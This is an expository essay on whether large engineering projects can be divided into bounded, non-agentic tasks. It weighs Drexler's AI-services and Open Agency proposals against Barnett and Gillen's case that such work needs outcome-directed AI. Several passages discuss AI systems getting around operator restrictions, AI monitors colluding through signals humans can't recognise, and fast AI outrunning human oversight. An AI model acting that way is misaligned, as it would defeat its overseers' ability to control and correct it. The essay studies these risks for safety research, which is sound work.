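# Whether transformative engineering projects can be divided into bounded, non-agentic tasks

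## What is being asked about large engineering projects

The Manhattan Project, an American wartime programme with British and Canadian support, produced the first atomic bombs in 1945. NASA's Project Apollo landed the first people on the Moon in 1969. Each achieved within a few years something engineers had never done before, and each took far more work than one person or laboratory could have supplied.

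The Manhattan Project had 125,310 workers at its peak in mid-1944, according to a once-secret personnel report that the historian Alex Wellerstein used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). He estimates that, with turnover, about half a million people worked on it before the war ended. Most of them built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, that made the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for a couple of thousand at most.

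Apollo relied mainly on contractors. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, a NASA history, reports that the agency's workforce at the height of the programme consisted of 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 in NASA's centres and 10,000 in universities, so about nine in ten worked for outside firms. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, from another NASA history, reports that contractor staff grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965.

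So no one person did the work of either project. It is harder to settle whether one person planned either project, or needed to. *Security and Secrecy* (2014), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, as "the only person knowledgeable about the entire project", and says he controlled its pace, priorities and direction. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on AI, draws the opposite lesson from spaceflight in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*: "no unified agent controls the whole, yet human-built spacecraft reach the Moon". Both descriptions could be correct, since they concern different projects. They may also rest on different ideas of how much a person must know to count as the planner of the whole.

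### Why writers on AI ask

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could use collections of AI services, each doing a bounded task on request, for even the most advanced engineering design. Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* that an AI able to carry out work on the scale of the Manhattan Project must choose its actions to reach an outcome.

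If transformative engineering can be divided into small, bounded tasks, systems weaker or narrower than a general artificial engineer might be able to do it. People could check each task against its own test, and no system would need a goal beyond its own task. If the work can't be divided that way, any AI able to do it may have to be an agent, meaning a system that acts to bring about an outcome and works around obstacles. Safety researchers care about the difference because those obstacles can include restrictions that operators have placed on the system.

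In an intermediate case, a project may require some planning towards the outcome, but little enough for people to do it themselves and leave the rest to AI. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes such an arrangement, in which competing AI systems propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks. How well it would work depends partly on how much planning a large project requires and how often the planners have to step back in. If they must step in every day, the project can move only as fast as they do.

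The Manhattan Project and Apollo already serve as models in AI policy. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan-style programme to build artificial general intelligence. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, replied that Apollo is the better model because it was public and civilian and spread its technology widely. They estimate that each programme took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year. The dispute is over secrecy and purpose. It doesn't address how either programme divided a single aim into several hundred thousand jobs, which is the part of the history relevant to AI services.

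### Bounded subtasks, agentic cognition and unified planners

A *bounded subtask* is a piece of work with a stated input, a stated output, a limited budget and a test of success that does not refer to the project's final goal. For example, an engineer might ask a colleague to calculate the stress at forty positions along a beam by Friday. The engineer supplies the bending moment *M* at each position, the distance *y* from the beam's neutral axis (the line where bending neither stretches nor compresses the material) to its surface, and a number *I* that describes the shape of the cross-section. The colleague calculates each stress from the formula σ = *My*/*I*, and another person recalculates a sample to check the results. Neither of them needs to know what the beam is for.

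The last part of the definition matters most. In a talk that EA Global published as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler described a service as something done "in bounded time with bounded resources", and in a later post on the Alignment Forum he again named time and budget as the constraints on a bounded task. By those two measures alone, the Apollo Moon landing was a bounded task, because it had a deadline and a budget, and the question of whether it divides into bounded tasks would be trivial. Drexler's usage suits his purpose of separating ordinary engineering from open-ended aims such as gaining as much power as possible. Deciding whether a project can be divided requires a stricter test, that a worker or a machine can complete each task without any view of the whole.

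*Agentic cognition* means choosing actions by their expected effect on an outcome in the world, and finding another approach when one is blocked. Barnett and Gillen give the example of a fusion rocket designer who has to test the steel a producer delivers, then renegotiate or change suppliers depending on the results. Calling the next supplier on a list of approved alternatives is still close to a bounded subtask, because somebody foresaw the failure and wrote down the remedy. But if no firm on the list can deliver, the designer might redesign the part for a weaker alloy, pay for repairs to the first supplier's furnace, or persuade another programme to give up some of its stock. The designer has to think of these options without a list, and judge them by whether usable steel would arrive in time.

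A *unified planner* is a single mind or system that holds the project's final goal and a model of the whole project over its full length. The engineering example is directing the entire programme, and Groves is the obvious candidate. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) reports that he regarded the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical components, as someone in charge of the whole project would. Groves fits the definition imperfectly, because he took charge in 1942, three years after the American work began. The leading scientists also generally knew the goal, by the museum's own account, though Groves knew an unusual amount about the rest of the project.

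A unified planner's model of the whole project can be coarse. A director has to know what each part is for and which parts must wait for others, but not how to weld a pipe. Drexler is surely right that no single person understands everything in a space programme, but that does not rule out a unified planner who has only a coarse model.

A project can depend on agentic cognition even if it has no unified planner. The designer looking for steel doesn't need a picture of the finished rocket. Ten thousand people might each find ways round local obstacles while nobody plans the whole project. Barnett and Gillen's argument is about the ability to get round obstacles, whereas Drexler's remark about the Moon is about control of the whole project, so both could be right about the history.

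### Four claims

The argument from large projects to AI services runs together four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Most of the labour divides into bounded subtasks.
2. People or systems can find the division without a planner who understands the whole.
3. Bounded work can integrate the parts, and can change the plan when an assumption fails.
4. What held for human workers holds for AI systems.

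Payrolls, job descriptions and staff turnover all bear on the first claim. Wellerstein reports that construction crews lost on average 20 per cent of their workers a month at Hanford and 17 per cent at Oak Ridge, while the rate among the people who operated the Oak Ridge plants was 6.6 per cent. At 17 per cent, departures add up to a whole crew about every six months. Work can continue with that much turnover only if a newcomer can take up a job from fairly short instructions, so most of these jobs cannot have depended on what one person had learned about the project. They may still not have met the full definition, because a new carpenter brings a trade and some common sense that no instruction sheet contains.

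Counting workers also doesn't show whether a project's success depended on a small share of the labour that could not be divided. Los Alamos held less than 2 per cent of the workforce at the peak. The first claim could be true of everyone else even if the bomb's designers did not work on bounded subtasks, or if the project could not have gone ahead without the few people who decided what the plants should make.

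The useful evidence on the second claim is about who divided up the work, when, and what they knew at the time. Organisation charts are a poor guide because they record the division people settled on and omit the ones they tried and dropped. Parts of the division may also have come from precedent or the existing specialities of firms, rather than from a planner's understanding. For example, the Army ran the bomb programme as an engineer district, which Wellerstein's account of the name shows was a standing form of organisation with a standing naming rule. Experiments can go further than archives here, because an experimenter can give an unfamiliar task to people or AI systems, let none of them see all of it, and watch whether they arrive at a workable division.

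Assessing the third claim requires records of problems that arose during projects. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* reports that NASA had to keep its organisation flexible and altered it when unexpected developments required it. The relevant details are who noticed each development, how much of the programme they had to understand to deal with it, and whether an existing procedure covered it. *The Program Management Concept*, also from a NASA history, describes a typical source of friction. Engineers resented it when scientists changed their instrument packages after the project's definition was complete, because each change disrupted the hardware work. Even if an instrument package and the spacecraft are both well-defined pieces of work, somebody has to decide which to change when they conflict, and the test for that decision is hard to state without mentioning the purpose of the flight.

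Historical records cannot establish the fourth claim, because all the workers were human. The objection that these workers were general agents, whatever their job descriptions said, applies to this claim. Experiments that withhold context from human workers or split long tasks among AI systems come closer to establishing it.

AI has also changed since *Reframing Superintelligence* was published in 2019. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that developers now adapt large general models to almost any task, much as people take up new jobs. Drexler accepts something similar in his Alignment Forum post, writing that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The system that fills in the stress table may therefore be able to do many other tasks. Limiting a task does not by itself make the system narrow or weak, so an argument for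 using narrow systems has to show separately that they can do the pieces of the project.

The argument that AI services could carry out a transformative project, with no system planning towards the outcome, depends on all four claims, and the consequences differ according to which one fails. If the second fails but the third holds, a planner, possibly a group of people, has to work out how to divide the project at the start but can then withdraw. If the third fails, the problem for the services view is more serious, because planning has to continue for as long as surprises keep arising. If the fourth fails, the historical projects are a poor guide to AI, whatever they show about people.

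### The three cases and the selection problem

This report includes the Manhattan Project because both sides rely on projects like it in their arguments, and because of what made it hard. It was a secret crash programme that began before anyone knew which methods would work. Barnett and Gillen call it "a central intuition pump" for the kind of task they have in mind. The US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) describes it as the organisational model for American "big science" in the decades that followed.

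Apollo differs in having had a public goal and a deadline, which President Kennedy had set. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* calls the goal "clear and unambiguous". With both fixed, the difficulty lay more in making the work of many firms fit together, so the case is most relevant to integration.

The third case is the semiconductor industry's roadmaps, shared plans in which competing chipmakers and their suppliers set out years ahead what each new generation of chips would require. No one owned the industry or could order its members to follow the plan, so this should be the case where a unified planner is easiest to do without. But the roadmaps guided a long series of improvements rather than the making of a single finished product, so a defender of unified planning can fairly ask whether this is the same kind of undertaking as the other cases.

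All three projects succeeded, which limits what they can prove. A success shows that an arrangement was sufficient, but not that it was necessary, because there is no way to observe how the Manhattan Project would have gone without Groves. One clear success without a unified planner would therefore be stronger evidence on whether a planner is necessary than several successes with one. Successes alone also cannot show how often projects with an equally careful division of labour failed. Adding the Soviet bomb project, for which Wellerstein has seen estimates of about 600,000 workers, would not fix this, because it succeeded too. The best partial remedy is to examine episodes within the projects where a method failed or two parts did not fit, since those show what an arrangement could not handle until somebody intervened. These episodes still call for some caution, because much of the Apollo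 record comes from NASA, which has an obvious reason to credit its own managers.

People also did the work at every level of all three projects, from the directors to the construction crews. A worker with a narrow job could still notice that a drawing looked wrong and ask about it or quietly correct it, and few such corrections would have left a written record. The work will therefore tend to look more bounded in the archives than it was, and the archives cannot show how the same projects would have gone if workers had done only what their instructions covered.

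## The argument that such projects need a planner aimed at the outcome

Barnett and Gillen start from the kind of task the Manhattan Project was, rather than from its payrolls or organisation charts, and infer what any system able to carry out such a task must be like. If the inference holds, something in the project had to direct the work towards the bomb, however many people had narrow jobs.

Their argument covers what they call *hard tasks*. Such a task has a very large search space, meaning that only a tiny share of the possible sequences of actions would succeed. People can specify it only by its outcome. It is also novel (it requires things the AI did not learn in training) and diverse (it requires a wide range of skills). Besides the Manhattan Project, their examples include Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the development of quantum mechanics.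 They exclude much useful work that they think AI systems can do safely, such as writing fairly simple code.

### From the task to the planner

The argument starts from the difference between defining a task by its actions and defining it by its outcome. A customer can give a baker exact instructions for a cake, or just ask for a cake and leave the method to the baker. Nobody has the instructions for curing cancer, so people can only define that task by its outcome, for example that a treatment removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. Similarly, in 1942 people could say what an atomic bomb should do, but nobody had the instructions for building one.

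These projects also run into varied obstacles. A programmer may have to invent a data structure to suit an unusual problem, and a researcher who lacks a skill must learn it or find a way to do without it. In 1944, a discovery about plutonium forced Los Alamos to drop one bomb design and reorganise around another. The right responses to such obstacles have little in common except that each still leads to the desired outcome. As the obstacles grow more varied, it becomes harder to write a rule that identifies the right responses without referring to that outcome, such as a fixed series of steps.

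Barnett and Gillen argue that writing down all the responses beforehand would take far too much computation. For example, if a project has twenty stages and one of ten things can happen at each, a manual needs 200 entries when the right response depends only on the latest event. If the response depends on everything that has happened so far, the last stage alone needs 10²⁰ entries. A manual of any length also fails when something happens that its writers did not foresee. It takes less computation to wait until an obstacle appears and then work out a response that still leads to the goal.

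They call a system that works this way *approximately consequentialist* because it chooses actions for their expected outcomes. "Approximately" allows for limits, like those of a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from a fall. They don't claim that such a system would use any means necessary, and they allow that it may also follow rules about how it acts. But they think an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind, and that some later obstacles may be restrictions its operators wanted to keep.

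This part of the argument seems sound to me for projects that resemble the long manual, but a clerk could run a project from the short one. A project is closer to the short manual when its parts seldom affect one another and its setbacks are of familiar kinds. The argument's force therefore depends on coupling, the degree to which a change in one part forces changes in others, and large, difficult projects differ in how coupled they are.

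### What makes a goal consequentialist

Barnett and Gillen also give a formal definition, which uses *mutual information*. This is a measure, in bits, of how much learning one thing reduces an observer's uncertainty about another. Let *a* stand for the early actions, *s* for the later state of the world, and *g* for whether the goal was achieved. A goal is consequentialist if

MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε,

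where ε is a small number. In words, once the observer knows how things turned out, learning what anyone did to get there tells them almost nothing more about whether the goal was achieved.

Suppose a buyer orders steel from firm A or firm B with equal probability, and each firm delivers usable steel by Friday half the time. If the goal is to have usable steel on Friday, an observer who looks in the warehouse that day knows whether the buyer succeeded. Knowing which firm the buyer chose adds no information about success, so the mutual information is zero and the goal is purely consequentialist.

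Now suppose that only firm A is approved, and the goal combines an outcome with a rule by requiring usable steel on Friday from an approved firm. If the warehouse is empty, the buyer has failed, and the firm's name still adds no information. If the steel is there, the observer needs the name to know whether the buyer succeeded, so the name provides one bit. Each case happens half the time, so the name provides half a bit on average. The rule alone, "order only from approved firms", has the opposite pattern to a consequentialist goal. Anyone who has seen the order already knows whether the buyer obeyed, so Friday's delivery adds no information.

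The result depends on what the observer counts as the state of the world. If an invoice in the warehouse names the firm, the observer can read the name there, the mutual information falls back to zero, and a rule about conduct becomes a goal about outcomes. Barnett and Gillen suggest counting only the facts relevant to the goal. That helps, but someone still has to judge which facts are relevant.

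The definition also covers small jobs. A colleague who fills in a table of beam stresses has a consequentialist goal by this test, since the finished table is right or wrong however the colleague did the arithmetic. Building a bomb differs from that job because the outcome is further off and more things can interfere with it. The goal also doesn't have to belong to one person. The definition fits the Manhattan Project as a whole, whatever a given chemist or welder wanted, because a working bomb in 1945 counted as success whichever route led to it.

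### Serial work and self-directed learning

Barnett and Gillen argue that the work cannot all be divided among many bounded services running at once, because much of it has to happen in order. Discoveries made along the way are necessary for later steps and change the course of the research. One of their examples is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on how nerves carry signals, which depended on an earlier observation that some squid have nerve fibres large enough to take an electrode. Another is integration in mathematics, which Bernhard Riemann could put on a rigorous footing in the nineteenth century only because others had already developed the theory of limits.

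An AI doing such work would have to learn facts and skills that nobody could have included in its training. The theory of shock waves that the bomb's designers needed is a fair example from the Manhattan Project. (Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations, are a weaker one, although Barnett and Gillen cite them too. Stanislaw Ulam had the idea in 1946, after the first bombs.)

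Barnett and Gillen then argue that the AI must decide for itself what to learn. A human supervisor could decide instead, but would need to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's knowledge, and the AI is better placed to know both. Some skills also look useful only in hindsight. If the supervisor asks the AI what it should learn next and agrees, the AI is still directing its own learning. The supervisor could refuse anything obviously harmful, which Barnett and Gillen count as a modest gain in safety.

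The point about order is right, but it doesn't show that one system has to take all the steps. Hodgkin and Huxley built on other people's knowledge of squid. Nearly two centuries separated Riemann from Newton and Leibniz, and no planner connected them. No one ever directed microbiology or quantum mechanics as a project either, though both are on the list of hard tasks. Evidently, people who publish their results but never share a plan can produce long chains of discovery. But those cases had no deadline. The Manhattan Project had about three years, and a project with so little time can't wait for someone to happen on the discovery it needs. So the historical examples suggest that a planner makes a chain of discoveries faster and better directed, not that the chain requires one.

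### Deep and shallow problem-solving

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated a related question in a long written conversation. Ngo suggested that people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic, and use them for AI safety research. He reasoned that a system trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the mental machinery that humans use to pursue goals.

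Yudkowsky thought that people who hope to divide such projects into bounded, non-agentic tasks underestimate how much different abilities have in common. He saw many hard problems as searches, in which a mind considers possible actions, predicts their results and keeps the ones whose results score well. A system trained to drive red cars very well can also drive blue ones. Similarly, he argued, humans prove theorems using deep patterns of thought that they first used to make stone tools and deal with other people, and an AI that acquired those patterns would be able to do much more than prove theorems.

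He contrasted these deep patterns with the shallow ones that he thought GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had memorised in enormous numbers. He conceded that an AI might achieve a lot in a narrow field with shallow patterns. With a wide enough memory and enough searching, he thought, it might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. But he said that AI safety research had little in common with that.

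Ngo next argued that natural selection did very little to fit human brains for science, so an AI as good as Einstein at science should be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true in a broad sense, but replied that until people knew what the two abilities shared, they would overestimate how far they could push the first without getting the second. When Ngo asked what the abilities shared, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone. His warning may still be right, since people often underestimate connections they can't see, but it does little to help an outsider judge how much planning ability a particular research task requires.

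Mathematics has since gone well beyond their example. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which independent mathematicians then verified with several proof-checking programs. This fits what Ngo expected of theorem-proving, but it is weaker evidence about large projects, because a program can check a proof line by line without any information about the proof's purpose. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky's comment that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". A Moon landing can be tested this way as a whole, but it is less clear whether its parts can be.

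### From the project to its parts

Even if the Manhattan Project as a whole chose its actions for their outcomes and worked out new strategies as it went, it doesn't follow that any one component did. The argument shows that whatever carries out the task must be approximately consequentialist, and in this case that was an organisation of more than a hundred thousand people.

A reader of the 2021 conversation raised much the same point with Yudkowsky. The reader distinguished systems that reliably bring about an outcome from systems that plan for it internally, and asked whether the first kind must always be the second. Yudkowsky asked to set the internal planning aside at first: "Understand the work before understanding the engines". That order is reasonable when asking whether a powerful system is dangerous, since its effects matter more than its design. But studying the system's effects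 can't settle whether people could build it from bounded parts, because that is a question about its design.

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler proposes an alternative that gives the stages of a project to separate systems. Someone gives several AI models a goal, and each model proposes plans, most of which are discarded. Other models criticise and compare the plans. Once someone has chosen a plan, further systems carry it out in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors report on the results so that the plan can change. Drexler thinks a single agent is fine for playing a board game or driving a car, which one person would normally do by making quick decisions. But building a factory or developing a drug takes many skills over a long time, and he sees no good reason to merge planning, deciding, working and auditing into one opaque process.

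In Drexler's scheme, people choose the plan, so no AI needs to have building the factory as its own goal. The planning model receives the goal as an instruction and does not pursue it further, and the system that pours the concrete has a task it can finish. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that a system assigned to complete a task on time and within budget has an incentive to use fewer resources, whereas an open-ended goal creates an incentive to gather more.

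According to Slate Star Codex's review of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler thinks a self-improving general agent is possible and assumes someone will eventually build one. He hopes that by then a wide range of AI services will be available to help people contain it. But he argues that ambitious projects don't need such an agent. The review adds that in Drexler's 2019 account, human researchers still apply what the services find. Someone could in theory automate every part of AI research, but it would be an odd project and "wouldn't be anybody's first choice".

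This design escapes only part of the argument for a planner. It gives the unified planner's job to people, but it still requires agentic cognition from the models. A model that proposes a route to a working reactor has to predict which actions would lead there, and a critic has to predict where the route would fail. If Barnett and Gillen are right about obstacles, both models need to be able to search for actions by their consequences, and to do so again each time the plan breaks down. They don't need a goal that lasts from one request to the next. That may make a large difference to safety, but the models would still need more agentic capability than the phrase "bounded services" suggests.

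Some critics doubt that the separation would hold. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected that any sensible developer of a single general AI would also make it write out its plans, so visible plans are not special to Drexler's design. The commenter added that a written plan isn't enough in either case, and that people should also examine what goes on inside the system. Barnett and Gillen worry that if one AI checks another, a weak checker won't understand the work, and a powerful one might cooperate with the system it is checking, through signals that people can't recognise. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* replies that competitors, critics and monitors have opposed roles and no shared goal to cooperate on. That seems a good answer if the systems really are different and have been trained for those roles, but it assumes that developers can control what goals the components end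 up with, which Barnett and Gillen spend much of their paper denying.

### How a group can have a goal that no member has

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain in detail how a group can be an agent in its own right. They count something as an agent if it represents the world, has motives, and can act on the two together. An organisation can meet that standard through its procedures, and those procedures can lead to outcomes that none of its members wanted.

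A board can pursue a goal that none of its members would have chosen. For example, a board of three might agree to build a reactor only if the design is sound, the site is safe and the supplier can deliver. The first member doubts only the design, the second only the site and the third only the supplier, so each thinks the board should not build. But if they vote on the conditions separately, each condition passes by two votes to one, and under its own rule the board goes ahead. It then hires builders, defends the decision and deals with delays to get the reactor built.

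The board could vote on the final decision instead, but then it would reject a reactor after finding that the reactor met every condition. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that meets a few modest requirements, such as treating all members alike and all questions alike, can guarantee that a group's judgements on connected questions will be consistent.

For Drexler's side, this breaks the step from the project to its parts. A group can pursue an outcome persistently, and change its approach when it meets an obstacle, although nobody in it is personally pursuing that outcome. The fact that the Manhattan Project behaved like a planner is therefore weak evidence that it contained one. (It may have had one anyway, in General Groves, but that takes evidence about Groves.)

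The same result is a problem for anyone who wants bounded tasks for safety. If a group of people can end up with a goal that none of them holds, so can a group of AI systems that propose, criticise and carry out plans for one another. An inspector might find no dangerous goal in any component, and the whole system could still get around its restrictions. Barnett and Gillen could accept List and Pettit's whole argument and say that the organisation is then the AI they are worried about. The board can correct its decision fairly easily, because any member can read the minutes, notice that everyone is against the reactor and ask for another vote. A human decision-maker in Drexler's scheme could do the same, but only with enough time to read the records of what the AI systems proposed and decided.

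### When the work outruns the people choosing

Barnett and Gillen put the most emphasis on time. They are interested in AI that speeds up research dramatically, using a factor of 30 from earlier work on AI control. At that speed, a project like the Manhattan Project would last about five weeks, and a decision that Groves could think over for a month would have to be made in a day.

The share of the work that people keep limits how much AI can speed up a project. If human decisions make up a tenth of the time a project takes, and still run at human speed, the project can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. For a project to go 30 times faster, the human share must fall to a thirtieth, or about 3 per cent. Barnett and Gillen make the same calculation starting from the speedup. They say that an AI which speeds up research 30 times does 97 per cent of the work,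 and is "very likely" able to do effectively all of it.

That last inference is doubtful, because it matters a great deal which 3 per cent is left. The Manhattan Project suggests as much, since the workers at Los Alamos who designed the bomb were a small share of the total. An AI could in principle do 97 per cent of a project's work and still be unable to decide what that work is for.

Barnett and Gillen further challenge Drexler's view with a worked example in their appendix. An AI research assistant quickly does four hours' worth of human work, then reports back to a researcher. Over the researcher's 12-hour day, a 30-fold speed-up means 360 hours of work, or 90 tasks, so the researcher has to understand the last result and set a new task every eight minutes. Barnett and Gillen think nobody could follow new research at that rate, and that the AI would in effect be choosing the direction.

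They also doubt that the four-hour limit could last. If the assistant forgets everything after each task, it will spend the next one catching up, like a scientist who joined the Manhattan Project for a single morning. If it remembers, it can build up skills and pursue plans across many tasks, so its work is no longer bounded in the way that made it look safe. Good written records might help a forgetful assistant catch up, since an AI can read much faster than a scientist, but the records would have to include things the last worker understood and might not think to write down.

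*Framework for a Hypercapable World* answers arguments from bottlenecks only in general terms, saying that AI will often get round them by breaking jobs into parts that suit it or by bypassing slow organisations. When the bottleneck is human choice, this answer supports Barnett and Gillen, who fear that slow humans will be bypassed. *Reframing Superintelligence* comes closer to a direct reply when it argues that human oversight need not hold up rapid progress in AI technology. But research on AI software is an easy case, because a bad result usually means no more than discarding a program, while a wrong decision about a plutonium plant could set the project back a year.

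Drexler's position is easier to defend when the physical work is slow. Designs may arrive 30 times faster, but concrete still has to set and reactors still have to run, and people can think while they wait. Human choice then doesn't delay the project, although the project isn't 30 times faster either. The difficulty is sharpest for work done mostly on computers, and for people who can't risk falling behind a rival.

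Longer tasks would also mean fewer decisions for the researcher in the example. With tasks of 40 hours, the researcher would make nine decisions a day, 80 minutes apart. With tasks of 360 hours, there would be one a day, which a careful person might manage. But 360 hours is nine weeks of full-time work, and a system working alone for that long on a new problem will meet obstacles that nobody listed when they set the task. It will have to either stop and ask, which brings back the interruptions, or decide for itself how to get around them.

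## How a project is cut into parts, and what coupling between the parts costs

A person or an AI system can work alone on one part of a project until someone else's work changes what that part has to do. That might take an hour or a year, depending on how tightly the parts are coupled. Engineers and organisation theorists have studied coupling for decades, and they can say fairly exactly how much a project gains from a good division or loses from a bad one.

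### Nearly decomposable systems

Much of this work goes back to a lecture by Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and helped to found AI research. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system *nearly decomposable* if its elements interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups. His example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those in any one room will be at nearly the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms may still differ. After several days the whole building will be at almost one temperature.

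In any system like this, each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behaviour. Once the temperature in a room has evened out, for example, a single thermometer is enough to track it. Simon thought the boundaries between departments in an organisation work much like the walls between the rooms.

A team in a nearly decomposable project can therefore work by itself for a while, and its manager can deal with the other teams through summaries. It is also more plausible that a planner with only a coarse model could direct a large project, since the planner would need roughly one summary per team. Both depend on drawing the boundaries between teams where coupling is weak. If two teams split tightly coupled work, each will disrupt the other within hours, too quickly for summaries to keep up.

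Simon admitted that near-decomposability is a strong condition, which "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems meet. He still thought it common in nature, because complex things form much faster from stable parts, and those without stable parts never had time to form. This explanation applies better to molecules and animals than to new machines, because an engineer may need a particular machine whether or not it divides neatly.

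### The watchmakers and the safe

Simon illustrates his argument about speed with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts and whose customers keep phoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts that hold together by themselves, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but when he answers the phone he loses only his work on the current one.

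Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million by Simon's figures. Hora finishes an assembly if he adds ten parts without a call, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about nine in ten. Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. He also loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption, 100 parts against Hora's five. But Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies for each watch. Tempus therefore takes about 20,000 × 20 ÷ 111, or 3,600, times as long to make a watch, which Simon rounds to 4,000.

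The correct ratio of Tempus's time to Hora's is nearer 2,000. Simon counts five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, but nine in ten of those attempts succeed, and a successful attempt takes ten parts. An exact count gives about 1,170 steps per watch for Hora and 2.3 million for Tempus. At one step a minute, Hora needs about 20 hours and Tempus more than four years without a break, so Simon's point still holds by a wide margin.

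Hora's advantage depends heavily on the size of the watch. For a watch of 100 parts, the same calculation gives about 173 steps for Tempus and 116 for Hora. Only a large project needs stable subassemblies. Errors in a long chain of reasoning do the same sort of damage as the watchmakers' phone calls if each error spoils everything after it. For this reason, some experimenters who split long tasks among AI systems have several systems vote on each step.

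Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if the safe is faulty, and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and will need only about 500. The click makes each dial a bounded subtask, because the burglar can tell that the dial is right without trying the door. Dividing up the work is of little use unless each part has its own test. Without the clicks, ten burglars could take a dial each, but none of them could tell when their dial was at the correct setting.

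### Hiding the decisions that may change

Hora's subassemblies stay finished, but engineers often have to reopen a part they thought was complete when a later decision affects it. The computer scientist David Parnas wanted to divide programs so that this would happen less often. His *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compares two ways of dividing a program that makes an index. The program takes each line of text, repeatedly moves its first word to the end, and prints all the resulting versions in alphabetical order. For example, "Stress in beams" would also appear as "in beams stress" and "beams stress in".

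The first division follows the steps of the work. One module reads the lines into memory, another makes the rearranged versions, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the others in order. The second division has an extra module that stores the lines, and the other modules can read or change a character only by calling its functions. If the programmers decide to pack the characters into memory differently, they have to alter every module in the first division, because all of them depend on the memory layout, but only the storage module in the second.

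The two programs might be identical once a computer has assembled them. They differ in how the programmers divided the work and in the *interfaces*, the agreed descriptions of everything one part may assume about another. With the first division, the groups must design the memory tables together before any of them can get far. With the second, they only have to agree on the names of some functions and their inputs and outputs, so they can start working separately much sooner.

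In the podcast episode *On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules*, the programmer Eric Normand reads out Parnas's closing passage. Parnas's rule is to begin with a list of the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and then to design each module to hide one of them from the rest. He thought it almost always a mistake to begin from a flow chart of the steps. Yet he reports that, in small experiments, most programmers would have divided the system in roughly that way.

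Looking for tidy tasks may not lead to a good division, because both of Parnas's divisions produce small modules with clear inputs and outputs that a programmer could test separately. The difference appears only when something changes. The rule also depends on foresight, because a list of likely changes contains only the ones somebody thought of. Parnas decided with hindsight that his second division had a mistake, even though he says a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two. He had specified the order in which one module would supply the rearranged lines, which ruled out some good designs for no benefit.

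Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that if each of *n* people must coordinate separately with every other, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels of communication. A team of 10 has 45 channels and a team of 100 has 4,950, or 110 times as many. If the 100 people instead form ten teams of ten, and one member of each team speaks for it, they need 495 channels, with 45 inside each team and 45 among the spokespeople. But one person can speak for a team only if the other teams don't need the details, which is Simon's condition again.

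### How rework spreads

Brooks's formula treats all channels alike, although some conversations matter much more than others. A *design structure matrix* is a table with a row and a column for each task, and the marks in a task's row show which other tasks it needs information from. Smith and Eppinger (1995), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, illustrate it with a simplified camera. The designers can set the specifications first and choose the concept second, because neither needs anything from a later task. But the shutter, viewfinder, body and film mechanism form a loop in which each depends, directly or indirectly, on the others. Whatever order the designers choose, someone has to start with a guess about another part and redo some work once that part is designed.

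Smith and Eppinger estimate how much work that causes by replacing the marks with numbers in what they call a *work transformation matrix*. The entry *A*(*i*, *j*) is the amount of rework that one unit of work on part *j* causes in part *i*. In the camera, for example, redesigning the whole shutter means redoing 30 per cent of the viewfinder. They assume that the designers work on all the coupled parts at once, in rounds, and that the rework in each round depends only on the work in the round before.

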